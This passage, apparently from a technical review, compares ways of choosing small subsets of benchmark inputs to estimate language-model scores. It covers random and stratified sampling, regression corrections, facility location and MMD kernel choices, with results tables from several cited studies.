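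BayesAME selects inputs at random when many of them have identical columns, because the new model may still treat those inputs differently. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that choosing deliberately in such cases could make estimates worse. This applied to MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks when the scores were only pass or fail. Using the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer made the columns differ more and greatly improved the estimates. Across seven benchmarks, BayesAME was more accurate than step-by-step versions of the other methods in nearly all cases.

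### Combining responses with coverage

Two replies to purely response-based selection come from prompt optimization, where a program proposes different instructions for a task and keeps those that give one model the best results. The test set therefore compares prompts instead of models, but choosing its inputs raises the same problem.

Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, warn that choosing only difficult inputs can select redundant ones. They propose a facility location objective that gives more weight to inputs a model is less confident about. Selecting a representative of a hard input raises the objective, but adding a second similar input raises it little further. They tested prompts on two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science questions. The small test sets held 1 percent of the mathematics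 questions and 10 percent of the science questions, and the large ones held 3.5 and 20 percent. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting prompts.

| Inputs chosen by | Small test sets | Large test sets | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 65.7 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Coverage only | 65.8 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Difficulty only (the model states its confidence) | 67.3 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Coverage weighted by difficulty | 67.8 | 66.4 | 67.1 |
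| Anchor points | 65.6 | 68.0 | 66.8 |

The combination did best with small test sets, where repetition is most wasteful, but difficulty alone was slightly better overall. These differences are small and come from a single prompt optimizer. Choosing inputs only to cover the texts did worse than choosing at random, which is the clearest result and supports using responses.

In *Select Smarter, Not More*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) combine coverage with discrimination. They fit a simple IRT model to the results so far, with prompts in place of models, and favour inputs on which it predicts the two best prompts will differ most. If those prompts differed only on questions about date formats, this rule alone would fill the test set with such questions. They therefore add a facility location term based on the words in each input. The sum is still submodular, so the greedy guarantee of 63 percent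 applies to a set built from scratch. In later rounds, the method replaces at most five of the 20 inputs, because a completely new test set would make scores hard to compare.

Across 36 tasks, this method had the highest average accuracy, 0.882, and ranked first on 14 of them. On 27 reasoning tasks with a small Llama model, it reached 0.893, compared with 0.817 for Nian and colleagues' method and 0.809 for a random set. Some of that gain may come from updating the test set as the prompts improve, since the other two methods do not.

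### Behaviour that only a new model shows

The main objection to all these methods is that earlier models' responses can't reveal behaviour that only a new model shows. If the new model passes P but fails Q, an evaluator who dropped Q as redundant will miss the failure. Inputs that every earlier model answered alike are a worse problem. Suppose every earlier model gave the same wrong answer to C in the ten-input example. C then has no disagreement and no relevance, so neither DISCO nor mRMR would favour it. The first model to pass C would get an estimate about 0.1 too low. Similarly, if every earlier model passed an input, these methods would miss a new model's failure on it.

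Rubinstein and colleagues answer that new models usually resemble old ones. DISCO's rankings were as accurate for newer models as for randomly selected ones, with correlations of 0.987 and 0.986. In a harder test, the researchers chose inputs using the weaker half of the models and ranked the best 30 percent. The weakest model they ranked scored about 8 points above the strongest one used to choose the inputs. DISCO's correlation fell to 0.892, only slightly above the 0.874 of a plain average over random inputs. The researchers consider a gap this large unrealistic, and suggest occasionally running the full benchmark on a new model to keep the gap small. But a developer whose new model is meant to surpass all earlier ones may face such a gap.

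Bowyer and colleagues are more cautious and advise against using their chosen questions on models much better or worse than the earlier ones, because such a model might pass or fail every question in the test set. For stronger models, they found that a different method, which corrects predictions using the new model's own results, works best. When they instead held out whole families of models, the gap between methods narrowed, but mRMR generally remained the best.

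BayesAME copes best when a new model differs from the earlier ones, because it keeps learning from the new model's results during the evaluation. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested it on the ten best models for each benchmark, after removing the next-best 20 percent from the earlier models. It still gave the most accurate estimates overall. As the test set grows, the estimate depends more on the new model's results, and it equals the true score once the evaluator has run the whole benchmark.

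These tests all evaluate the methods by average scores and rankings. A new kind of failure on one input in 200 lowers the average by at most half a point, well within an interval of plus or minus one point. BayesAME could therefore stop with an accurate score before running that input. An evaluator who needs to find such failures has to keep part of the budget for inputs chosen at random or from the inputs' text, without using earlier models' responses.

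## Whether selected inputs measure a model better than a random sample

Choosing inputs deliberately means relying on something that may be wrong, either a kernel that misjudges which inputs are alike or earlier models that behave differently from the new one. A random sample relies on neither. If every input in the pool has the same chance of selection, the sample's expected score equals the pool's mean score, whatever the model does. A single sample will usually be somewhat too high or too low, but the evaluator can work out the typical size of this error from the results themselves. For a pass rate p on n inputs, it is:

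standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model passes 144 of 200 randomly drawn prompts, its estimated pass rate is 72 percent, with a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is about two standard errors either side, or roughly 66 to 78 percent. An evaluator can't calculate such an interval for a deliberately chosen set, because the bounds on its error depend on quantities the evaluator doesn't know.

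The drawback is the width of the interval. To narrow it to two points either side, the evaluator would need about 1,900 prompts.

### Stratified sampling

Stratified sampling reduces the error and keeps most of these advantages. The evaluator divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a fixed number of inputs at random from each. Suppose a large pool has the example's mix of 60 percent A, 30 percent B and 10 percent C. A simple random sample of 100 inputs has a standard error of 4.5 points. If the evaluator instead draws exactly 60 A, 30 B and 10 C inputs, only the variation within each kind remains:

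√((0.6 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0) / 100) = 0.035

The error is now 3.5 points, and a simple random sample would need 160 inputs to match it.

The strata can be benchmarks, topics or clusters of embeddings. If the embeddings are poor and every cluster contains the same mix of easy and hard inputs, the error goes back up to about 4.5 points, but the score is still correct on average. If a selection method uses the same embeddings to pick particular inputs, the score can be wrong even on average.

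In the ten-input example, stratified sampling, which draws one input of each kind at random, gives the same estimate as weighted facility location when the results are weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The two methods differ when the inputs in a group vary, because facility location picks a central input rather than a random one. Central inputs give a steadier estimate if their scores are typical of the group, but a biased one if they are easier or harder than the rest. Studies meant to show the value of careful selection should therefore compare it with a stratified random sample as well as a simple one.

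### A comparison on 35 benchmarks

Yao and colleagues collected the results of 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, on their pool of 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, which cover tool use, coding, instruction following, knowledge and mathematics. About 4 percent of the results were missing, and they filled these in with predictions. They split the models into three groups of six, then repeatedly used two groups to tune the selection methods and the third to test them. The methods selected between 70 and 200 prompts.

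They report two measures of error. The overall error is the gap between a model's estimated and true average score, divided by the true score. For a model that truly scores 0.60, an overall error of 0.05 means the estimate is off by 0.03. The capability error is calculated the same way for each of the five capabilities and then averaged, so an overestimate on one capability cannot cancel an underestimate on another.

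| Prompts chosen by | Capability error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 80 prompts | Capability error, 200 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location on text | 0.141 | 0.050 | 0.113 | 0.053 |
| Random draw | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.174 | 0.079 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.254 | 0.080 | 0.141 | 0.061 |
| DPP, covariance kernel | 0.266 | 0.077 | 0.159 | 0.075 |
| k-centre on text | 0.290 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
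| DPP, cosine kernel | 0.405 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.118 |
| Correlation with models' average scores | 0.486 | 0.400 | 0.469 | 0.371 |
| Hardest first | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.684 | 0.678 |

Facility location had errors 33 to 40 percent lower than the random draw. Only two of the 13 selection methods had a lower capability error than the random draw at 80 prompts, and only five did at 200. The two DPPs in the table differ only in their kernels. The covariance kernel subtracts the average embedding before it compares prompts, so features common to all the prompts no longer make them similar.

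Choosing the hardest prompts first gives an estimate that is about 42 points off for a model whose true score is 0.60, because most models fail these prompts. A larger budget barely reduces the error, which comes from bias rather than chance. Hard prompts may still be useful for finding failures or separating strong models, but neither measure tests this.

Facility location can also use IRT embeddings, which describe each prompt by numbers fitted to earlier models' answers. At 80 prompts, this raised the overall error from 0.050 to 0.141, well above that of a random draw. With only 12 earlier models, the embeddings were unstable. When the researchers fitted them to different sets of models, the rank correlation between the resulting prompt similarities was 0.92 for the benchmark FollowBench but only 0.30 for NexusBench. Text embeddings do not change with the models available, but they had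 no clear advantage on the capability error. At 200 prompts, that error was 0.113 with text embeddings and 0.107 with IRT embeddings, a difference well within the error bars.

### How much of the gain comes from stratification

Part of facility location's advantage may come from the way it divided the prompts among benchmarks. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which in effect stratified the selection and stopped it from concentrating on one benchmark. They also tested facility location without this rule. It still beat the random draw at every budget in their plots, but they do not report the numbers. They also do not say whether the random draw was stratified.

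How the baseline drew its prompts could matter a great deal, because the benchmarks differ enormously in size. MMLU and MMLU-Pro supply 42 percent of the prompts, while AIME 2025 supplies only 30 prompts. If the baseline drew uniformly from the whole pool, 80 prompts would come from about 18 of the 35 benchmarks on average, and 200 prompts from about 25. A benchmark with no chosen prompt drops out of the estimated average but still counts in the true one. A benchmark with one chosen prompt is scored on that prompt alone, and its score counts as much in the estimated average as one based on 40 prompts.

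Going from 80 to 200 prompts cut the overall error only from 0.084 to 0.079. At the usual rate for random samples, it should have fallen to about 0.053. An unstratified baseline would explain the smaller drop.

A rough calculation shows how a stratified sample might have done. Suppose it divides the prompts as evenly as possible among the 35 benchmarks, each answer is a pass or a fail, and the model's true score is 0.60 on every benchmark. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the average error is about four fifths of that, or 2.8 points. Dividing by the true score gives an overall error of 0.046, compared with 0.053 for facility location. With 80 prompts, the overall error is 0.074, compared with 0.050 for facility location. The capability error is about 0.17 with 80 prompts, compared with 0.141 for facility location, and about 0.10 with 200, compared with 0.113. Relative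 errors would be larger for weaker models, and absolute errors would be smaller for models whose scores vary between benchmarks. But the calculation suggests that stratified sampling could match facility location at the larger budget, and that careful selection within benchmarks helps mainly when each has only two or three prompts.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. At 80 prompts, the capability errors of facility location and the random draw have standard errors of 0.030 and 0.022. If the two are independent, the gap of 0.072 between them is slightly less than two standard errors. The standard errors reflect only the variation between three groups of models, so they cannot show whether the result would hold on other benchmarks. Facility location came first at nearly all of the 27 budgets tested, with an average rank of 1.1, but this is weaker evidence than 27 independent tests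 would be, because every budget used the same models and the same pool.

### Random samples with a regression

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* that the choice of inputs matters much less than how the evaluator turns the results into a score. They tested 11 methods on 18 language benchmarks and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using results from roughly 80 to 450 models per benchmark. In their main test, the methods had the full results of a random three quarters of the models and had to estimate the full score of each remaining model from its results on 50 inputs.

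One method draws the questions at random but uses a ridge regression fitted to the earlier models instead of a plain average. The researchers also searched 10,000 random sets for the one that gave the best predictions. The table gives average errors in points, first for new models that resemble the earlier ones and then for stronger models.

| Choice of questions | Method of estimating the score | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
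|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | Ridge regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points | Weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Clusters of IRT parameters | tinyBenchmarks' mixture | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random | Corrected predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

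For similar models and 50 questions, the regression reduced the error by 1.9 points without any selection. The search through 10,000 sets reduced it by only another 0.2. Anchor points without regression did no better than a random sample. In Rubinstein and colleagues' results for DISCO, most of the improvement also came from the method of estimating the score.

The regression is less accurate when the new models are better than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by using the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and estimating the scores of the top 30 percent. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points, because it had been fitted to the relationship between results on the chosen questions and full scores among weak models, and that relationship did not hold for the strong ones. Running four times as many questions reduced the error only to 11.1 points. The plain average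 doesn't use the earlier models, so it was as accurate as before.

Errors also depended on how much a new model agreed with the earlier ones, not just on its strength. Agreement here means how often the models passed and failed the same questions, beyond what chance would produce. On most benchmarks, nearly every method had larger errors for models that agreed less with the earlier ones, with the plain average again the exception.

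### Correcting a random sample with predictions

The method in the last row of the table uses earlier models without depending on them so heavily. It is called augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). From the new model's results on the random sample, it learns to predict that model's result on any question from the earlier models' results on the same question. It then adjusts the sample's average:

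estimate = sample average + (share of questions not run) × (average prediction on questions not run − average prediction on questions run)

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the new model passes 60 percent of a random 50. The predictions average 0.62 on those 50 questions and 0.70 on the other 950. The sample was apparently harder than the rest of the benchmark, so the method raises the estimate to 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.676. If all the predictions are too high by the same amount, the difference between the two averages stays the same, so the estimate doesn't change. If the predictions are worthless, the adjustment adds little, and the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows, provided the questions are drawn at random.

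With 50 questions and stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The average improvement was a modest 13 percent and shrank to 2 percent with 200 questions. Bowyer and colleagues also found AIPW to be the best method for models stronger than the earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues add that even for similar models, no method beats a plain random sample of twice the size. Their averages only partly support this. A plain sample of 100 questions had an error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.9 for a regression on 50 questions. A plain sample of 200 had an error of 2.1 points, the same as a regression on 100. Doubling the sample is therefore a fair substitute for the regression, and it needs no earlier results.

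### Two studies in which selection helped

Bowyer and colleagues took their pass-or-fail results from two of the leaderboards that Zhang and colleagues had used, but judged selection more favourably. With 30 or 50 earlier models, questions chosen by mRMR gave lower errors than the search through 10,000 random sets. Both methods used the same quadratic regression, so the choice of questions must account for at least some of the difference. For continuous scores, such as ratings of document summaries, mRMR did not consistently beat the search.

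Their conditions suited selection. They drew the earlier models from across the whole range of scores, which leaves few new models outside it. Their test sets also held 5 to 15 percent of each benchmark, or 600 to 1,800 questions for MMLU-Pro, compared with 50 in the other study.

The evidence for selection is stronger for audio models. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, compared ten methods on 18 models that take part in spoken conversation. The pool had about 16,000 examples from 40 tasks, such as transcribing speech and following spoken instructions. In each of 300 trials, the methods had access to the full results of 12 models and estimated the scores of the other six. The random baseline gave every task the same expected share of the test set, which made it a fairer comparison than a uniform draw from a pool where some tasks have many more examples than others. The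 table gives the correlation between the estimated scores and the scores on the full pool.

| Examples chosen by | 10 examples | 50 examples | 200 examples | Examples needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw balanced by task | 0.559 | 0.856 | 0.959 | 164 |
| Random draw with ridge regression | 0.544 | 0.791 | 0.940 | 300 |
| Greatest variation in earlier models' scores | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.804 | More than 1,000 |
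| Equal numbers from ten levels of difficulty | 0.608 | 0.863 | 0.964 | 157 |
| Anchor points | 0.797 | 0.907 | 0.952 | 155 |
| Clusters of text embeddings | 0.466 | 0.877 | 0.936 | 350 |
| Clusters of text, sound and earlier scores | 0.651 | 0.934 | 0.977 | 67 |

The best method grouped examples by their text, their sound, earlier models' scores and whether they involved audio input or output. It reached a correlation of 0.95 with 67 examples, while the random draw needed 164. Using text alone was usually no better than the random draw, perhaps because a text embedding does not capture an accent or background noise. Stratifying by difficulty, measured from earlier models' scores, helped slightly at every sample size.

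Correlation is a less strict measure than the errors used in the other studies, because an error that all the models share doesn't affect it. These results are therefore better evidence about comparing models than about measuring any one of them.

The full benchmark is only a substitute for what users want. When Gan and colleagues collected 776 ratings from people who had talked with seven of the models, the full benchmark and the small test sets both had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings. No selection method that aims to reproduce the benchmark's scores could have closed the remaining gap, because it came from the benchmark. A regression fitted to the ratings raised the correlation to 0.98 with selected examples, which was higher than with random examples or the whole benchmark, but seven models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

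### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between these results comes from how many earlier models each study used. A ridge regression on 50 questions has 50 weights to estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, the regression was fitted to at least 60 earlier models and greatly improved on a plain random sample. In the audio study, it was fitted to only 12 and made the sample's results worse. Twelve models were also too few to produce stable IRT embeddings in the study of 35 benchmarks.

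When results from thousands of earlier models are available, careful selection clearly works better than random selection. Yao and colleagues used a leaderboard of 5,451 models to test how well a model's scores on some of MMLU's 57 subjects predict its scores on the others. They used about 3,800 models to learn how scores on different subjects are related. Five subjects chosen by facility location explained 91.8 percent of the variation in the remaining scores, while random selection needed 15 subjects to explain as much. Few evaluators have that many earlier results, but the method in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) may help because it can learn from earlier models that answered different questions.

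Selection also tends to help most when the sample is small. With 10 audio examples, the correlation was 0.797 for anchor points and 0.559 for the random sample. With 200, the random sample was slightly ahead. Chance errors shrink as a sample grows, but bias in how the inputs were chosen may not. In Zhang and colleagues' main test, going from 50 to 200 questions cut the error by more than half for a plain random sample but by only a third for anchor points.

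An evaluator can trust a method that learns from earlier models only as far as the new model resembles them. A developer who compares versions of the same model during training can reasonably use a regression. For a model meant to surpass all earlier ones, a random sample or AIPW is safer. Selection from texts should also be safe, since it uses earlier models for little more than tuning, but Yao and colleagues did not test it separately on stronger models.

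The studies also differ in what they hold fixed. In the comparison on 35 benchmarks, every method estimated the score with a plain average, so any difference had to come from the choice of prompts. A regression already corrects for a sample that happens to be easy or hard, so careful selection improves its estimate less. Some choices of prompts only make sense with a particular way of estimating the score. For example, questions of medium difficulty are informative for a regression, but their plain average would understate a strong model's score on a mostly easy benchmark. The methods that picked the hardest or most correlated prompts therefore did poorly partly because the comparison used plain averages.

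### The cost of selecting inputs

Selection methods usually take little computing time. On ImageNet, with 50,000 images and 110 models, Zhang and colleagues needed 0.02 seconds to fit a regression to a random sample, 84 seconds to find anchor points and 29 minutes to fit tinyBenchmarks' method, without graphics processors. mRMR is much faster than anchor points or tinyBenchmarks on pass-or-fail results. Selecting from texts requires embedding every prompt, but only once.

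Collecting earlier models' results costs far more. Gan and colleagues used about 1,520 hours of GPU time and $2,400 in fees to run 18 models on their full pool. Their best method needs the results of 12 earlier models on 16,000 examples, or 192,000 runs. It then reaches a correlation of 0.95 with 97 fewer examples per new model than a random draw. An evaluator who had to collect those results from scratch would need to test about 2,000 new models before the method saved as many runs as it used. Compared with running the full pool on every new model, the method would make up for those runs after about 12 new models, but a random sample saves nearly as many runs with no preparation. Selection is therefore worthwhile only when the earlier results already exist.

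Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, tested methods for a related task, choosing training data for image classifiers. They gave each method the same total time for selection and training, then compared the accuracy of the resulting classifiers. At all 16 time limits, the most accurate classifier came from either a form of random sampling or training on the full dataset. Scanning the whole dataset took up 95 to 99 percent of selection time, and this scan takes just as long however few examples the method keeps. Herding would have lost at every time limit even if its selection had taken no time.

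These results do not transfer directly to evaluation, because a small test set can score a model accurately even if training on it would not produce an accurate classifier. An evaluator can also reuse the same test set on hundreds of models, so selecting it adds little work per model.

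## How the choice of kernel decides what counts as covered

In the comparison on 35 benchmarks, changing only the kernel of a determinantal point process raised its capability error by about half at 80 prompts. Whether a test set looks complete also depends on the kernel, because checking that every input has a near neighbour, or that the proportions match, requires a measure of which inputs are alike.

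Suppose the evaluator has chosen A, A and B from the ten-input example. The table shows what three different kernels imply about this test set.

| Kernel | Witness at A | Witness at B | Witness at C | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are separate kinds | −0.067 | −0.033 | +0.100 | 0.0156 |
| B and C count as one kind | −0.067 | +0.067 | +0.067 | 0.0089 |
| Each input resembles only itself | −0.233 if tested, +0.100 if not | −0.233 if tested, +0.100 if not | +0.100 | 0.233 |

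If the kernel treats B and C as one kind, that kind makes up 40 percent of the pool and a third of the test set. The witness is therefore +0.067 at both, and C no longer stands out. The squared MMD also falls, so the same three inputs appear to match the pool better than before.

If each input resembles only itself, every set of three inputs has the same squared MMD of 1/3 − 1/10 ≈ 0.233, including a set of three A inputs. The seven untested inputs all have the same witness value, so any choice among them is arbitrary.

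All three kernels are positive definite, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one over another. A claim that a test set covers a pool is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kernel.

### Bandwidth and the median rule

With a Gaussian kernel, changing the bandwidth can be enough to merge two kinds. Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, with the A inputs at 0, the B inputs at 1.5 and C at 2. For the same test set of A, A and B, the results are:

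| Bandwidth | Similarity of B and C | Witness at A | Witness at B | Witness at C | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | −0.067 | −0.033 | +0.100 | 0.0155 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | −0.067 | +0.003 | +0.088 | 0.0131 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 | −0.062 | +0.032 | +0.059 | 0.0090 |
| 10 | 0.998 | −0.003 | +0.001 | +0.003 | 0.0004 |

At a bandwidth of 0.2, the kernel separates the three kinds almost perfectly. At 10, all the inputs look alike, so even a very bad test set seems to match the pool. A test set containing only C has a squared MMD of 0.036, compared with 1.26 when the kinds are separate. A very small bandwidth can also cause problems with a real pool, because most of its texts have different embeddings and each one then resembles only itself.

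The bandwidth is usually set by the median rule, which uses the median distance between pairs of inputs. According to *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, this often works well but fails when the scale of the difference between two samples doesn't match the scale of the overall variation in the data. The example has this problem. A and B inputs make up most of the pool, so the median distance is 1.5, the distance between A and B. The distance between B and C is only a third as large, so the kernel treats B and C inputs as very similar.

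At that bandwidth, the witness is positive at B, although B already has slightly more than its share of the test set. The largest absolute value is at A, so MMD-critic would pick another A input as its first criticism. An evaluator who keeps the sign would still find C. Trying several bandwidths is safer, for example a quarter, a half, one and two times the median. The average of several Gaussian kernels is also a kernel, so the evaluator can combine the bandwidths instead of choosing one.

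### Kernels that can detect any difference

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD between two distributions is zero only when they are identical. A Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the plain inner product of two embeddings is not, because its MMD compares only the average embeddings. Suppose a pool has 50 inputs with embedding −1, 50 with embedding +1 and one with embedding 0. The pool's average is 0, so the MMD between the pool and a test set containing only the input at 0 is zero, although that test set represents none of the other 100 inputs.

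A Gaussian kernel on embeddings is characteristic for the texts as long as no two different texts have the same embedding, but it can still be a poor choice for a particular purpose. With a bandwidth of 10, the kernel in the example is still characteristic, but the squared MMD is only 0.0004 for a test set that leaves out a tenth of the pool. The same paper points out that characteristic kernels differ in how well they detect a difference from a limited number of samples.

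High-dimensional embeddings make differences harder to detect. If 1,024-dimensional embeddings all have length 1 and point in random directions, the cosine similarity of two embeddings has a standard deviation of only about 0.03. If the evaluator then sets the bandwidth by the median rule, about 95 percent of pairs have a kernel similarity between 0.35 and 0.39. Each input is about equally similar to all the others, so the squared MMD is close to 0.63 × (1/m − 1/n) for every set of m inputs from a pool of n, and the choice of set is again nearly arbitrary, even with a standard bandwidth setting.

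Unlike random vectors, real embeddings tend to cluster by topic, so the problem is usually less severe. An evaluator can check for it by plotting the similarities of a few thousand random pairs. If nearly all of them fall in a narrow band, the kernel barely distinguishes between inputs and is little help in selecting them. Previous research has justified the median rule in high dimensions for distributions with different averages. That result doesn't help much with finding a rare kind of input, because leaving out a kind that makes up one in a thousand inputs hardly changes the average embedding.

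### When greedy selection has a guarantee

The choice of kernel also affects whether MMD-critic's greedy method is sure to find a good set of prototypes. Szabó and Jitkrittum list the same sufficient conditions:

- No similarity is negative.
- Every input has the same positive similarity to itself.
- An input's similarity to itself is greater than the sum of its similarities to all the others.
- The similarity of any two different inputs is at most an input's similarity to itself divided by n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3, where n is the size of the pool.

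The last condition is so strict that it implies the one before it. In a pool of ten inputs where each has similarity 1 to itself, no two different inputs could have a similarity above 1/1,177. For a pool of 1,000, the limit is about one billionth. A Gaussian kernel can meet the condition if all the embeddings are different and the bandwidth is small enough, but in a pool of 1,000 the two closest inputs would have to be at least about 4.6 bandwidths apart.

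Under such a kernel, each input has almost no similarity to any other. In the pool of 1,000, the squared MMDs of any two sets of the same size would differ by at most about three billionths. The guarantee therefore applies only when it makes almost no difference which inputs the method picks.

The empty set, from which the greedy method starts, causes a further problem. The method maximises the pool's average internal similarity minus the squared MMD, and both sets of slides give the empty set a value of 0. Under the conditions above, a set of m inputs has a value of about 2/n − 1/m, which is close to −1 for the first input and stays negative until the set contains half the pool. The first pick therefore lowers the objective, which violates the standard guarantee's condition that adding an input never lowers it. Szabó's formulas do not cover the step from no inputs to one because they contain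 the term 1/m, which is undefined when m = 0.

Adding 1.5 to the value of every non-empty set would fix this, but the guarantee would then be very weak. With 1,000 inputs and a budget of 100, the best set would have a value of about 1.49, and any two inputs would have a value of about 1.00, which is already more than 63 percent of the best.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for greedy selection to work well. In the example with three separate kinds, two A inputs have a similarity of 1, far above the limit. The objective does not have diminishing returns either, since adding B to the empty set lowers it by 0.40 while adding B to a set with one A input raises it by 0.20. The greedy method still found the best set of three. An evaluator can test a greedy set by swapping each chosen input for others in the pool and checking whether the MMD falls.

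ProtoDash, which gives each prototype a nonnegative weight, has a more useful guarantee. Gurumoorthy et al. report that it works with any symmetric positive definite kernel. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), which presents the same method, proves that its objective is weakly submodular, meaning that the gains from adding several inputs separately add up to at least a certain fraction of the gain from adding them together. The guarantee for greedy selection weakens as that fraction falls. The first pick is not a problem, because the method can give an unhelpful input zero weight.

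### What different features can distinguish

Since any kernel on embeddings is also a kernel on inputs, an evaluator can choose the features separately from the kernel. But the features limit which inputs the kernel can distinguish. If two prompts have the same embedding, a Gaussian kernel gives them a similarity of 1 at every bandwidth.

A string kernel compares two texts directly, by the short runs of characters they share. "Refund" and the misspelling "refnud" each contain four runs of three characters, but they share only "ref". If the kernel uses the cosine similarity of the counts, their similarity is 0.25. The similarity of "refund" and "repayment" is 0, because they share no run of three characters. A text embedding would probably place all three words close together.

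| Features | Differences they can register | Main weakness | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of characters | Spelling, spacing and format | Paraphrases look unrelated | The texts |
| Text embeddings | Topic and meaning | Typos and small changes may barely register | An embedding model |
| The tested model's hidden states | Anything that changes the model's internal processing | Many such changes do not affect the answer | Access to the model's internals |
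| The tested model's gradients | Which parameters would change if the model trained on the input | Costly to compute and store | The model's parameters |
| The tested model's outputs | Differences in the answers | Not available until the model has run | Answers to every candidate input |

A string kernel might distinguish a question from its misspelt versions in *Brittlebench*, which a text embedding may treat as the same. But it would not recognise that two differently worded questions test the same knowledge. An evaluator can use both by averaging or multiplying the two similarities, since either operation gives another kernel. If a question and its misspelt copy have a similarity of 1 in meaning and 0.25 in spelling, the average is 0.625 and the product is 0.25. Multiplying therefore suits an evaluator who wants inputs to count as alike only if they are alike in both respects.

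Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it reads a text. They reflect the model's behaviour more closely than embeddings from a separate model do, but two inputs with distant hidden states can still produce the same answer. The evaluator also has to choose which layer to use.

Kim and colleagues proposed bringing the model into MMD-critic with the Fisher kernel, which is based on gradients. An input's gradient shows how training on that input would change the model's parameters. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) later used the kernel in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* to look for the training examples most responsible for a given set of predictions. That helps explain a model's known behaviour, whereas an evaluator wants to choose inputs before the behaviour is known.

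A model's outputs are the most direct evidence of its behaviour, but an evaluator who already has its answer to every candidate input doesn't need to select inputs. The evaluator can use earlier models' answers instead, though features fitted to only a few models' answers can be unstable, as in the comparison on 35 benchmarks.

### Learning a kernel from two samples

An evaluator can also learn the kernel from data. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* presents a way to find the kernel that best separates two samples. An evaluator might use it to compare a pool of benchmark prompts with a log of real usage.

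It would be natural to look for the kernel with the largest MMD, but a kernel can give a large MMD on one pair of samples by chance. For large samples, the method instead maximises this ratio:

(estimated squared MMD) / (estimated standard deviation of that estimate)

A high ratio means the difference is large compared with the noise. The method can adjust the kernel's settings and the function that extracts the features. It can also learn a separate scale for each feature, which helps show where the two samples differ.

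The evaluator has to divide the data in two, learn the kernel on one part and test for a difference on the other. Otherwise the kernel may have picked out accidents of the sample. The evaluator then pools the prompts in the second part, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the MMD each time. If the original MMD is larger than 95 percent of these values, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

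Learning a kernel works best with large samples. A test set of 100 inputs leaves only 50 to learn from, which is very few for a kernel with many settings. The learned kernel also separates the texts themselves rather than the model's behaviour on them. If customers write in lower case and benchmark authors do not, it may rely mainly on capital letters, even if the model ignores them. An evaluator can use the result to see how the pool differs from real usage, but not whether the difference affects the model's scores.

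### A kernel that combines hidden states and gradients

The best recent evidence on how much these choices matter comes from selecting training data. *ICLHerd* (Wen and Mou, 2026) used herding to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of about 5.8 million so that they resembled a sample of the target task. Wen and Mou trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection and measured its score on the task.

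Their kernel is exp(κ · s), where s is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors. For unit-length vectors, this is a Gaussian kernel multiplied by a constant, with κ equal to 2 divided by the squared bandwidth. Multiplying κ by ten therefore shrinks the bandwidth to about a third. The fused version is a weighted average of two such kernels, one on hidden states and one on gradients.

Neither hidden states nor gradients scored best on both of the tasks analysed in detail. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, hidden states scored 61.6 and gradients 52.8. On MLQA, which asks questions in seven languages, hidden states scored 51.1 and gradients 60.2. The fused kernel had the highest average, with 59.1 on GSM8K and 60.6 on MLQA. An evaluator who does not know which features matter may have good reason to combine several.

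The shape of the kernel mattered too. With fused features, a Gaussian kernel averaged 59.5 over the two tasks and the exponential cosine kernel 59.9, while plain cosine similarity averaged only 52.6. Wen and Mou also varied κ around the value given by the median rule, leaving out herding's penalty for similar examples:

| κ as a multiple of the median rule's value | GSM8K | MLQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56.6 | 60.8 |
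| 1 | 56.3 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 59.7 |
| 10 | 58.8 | 43.1 |
| 30 | 55.9 | 44.6 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 45.3 |
| Random selection, for comparison | 40.3 | 48.3 |

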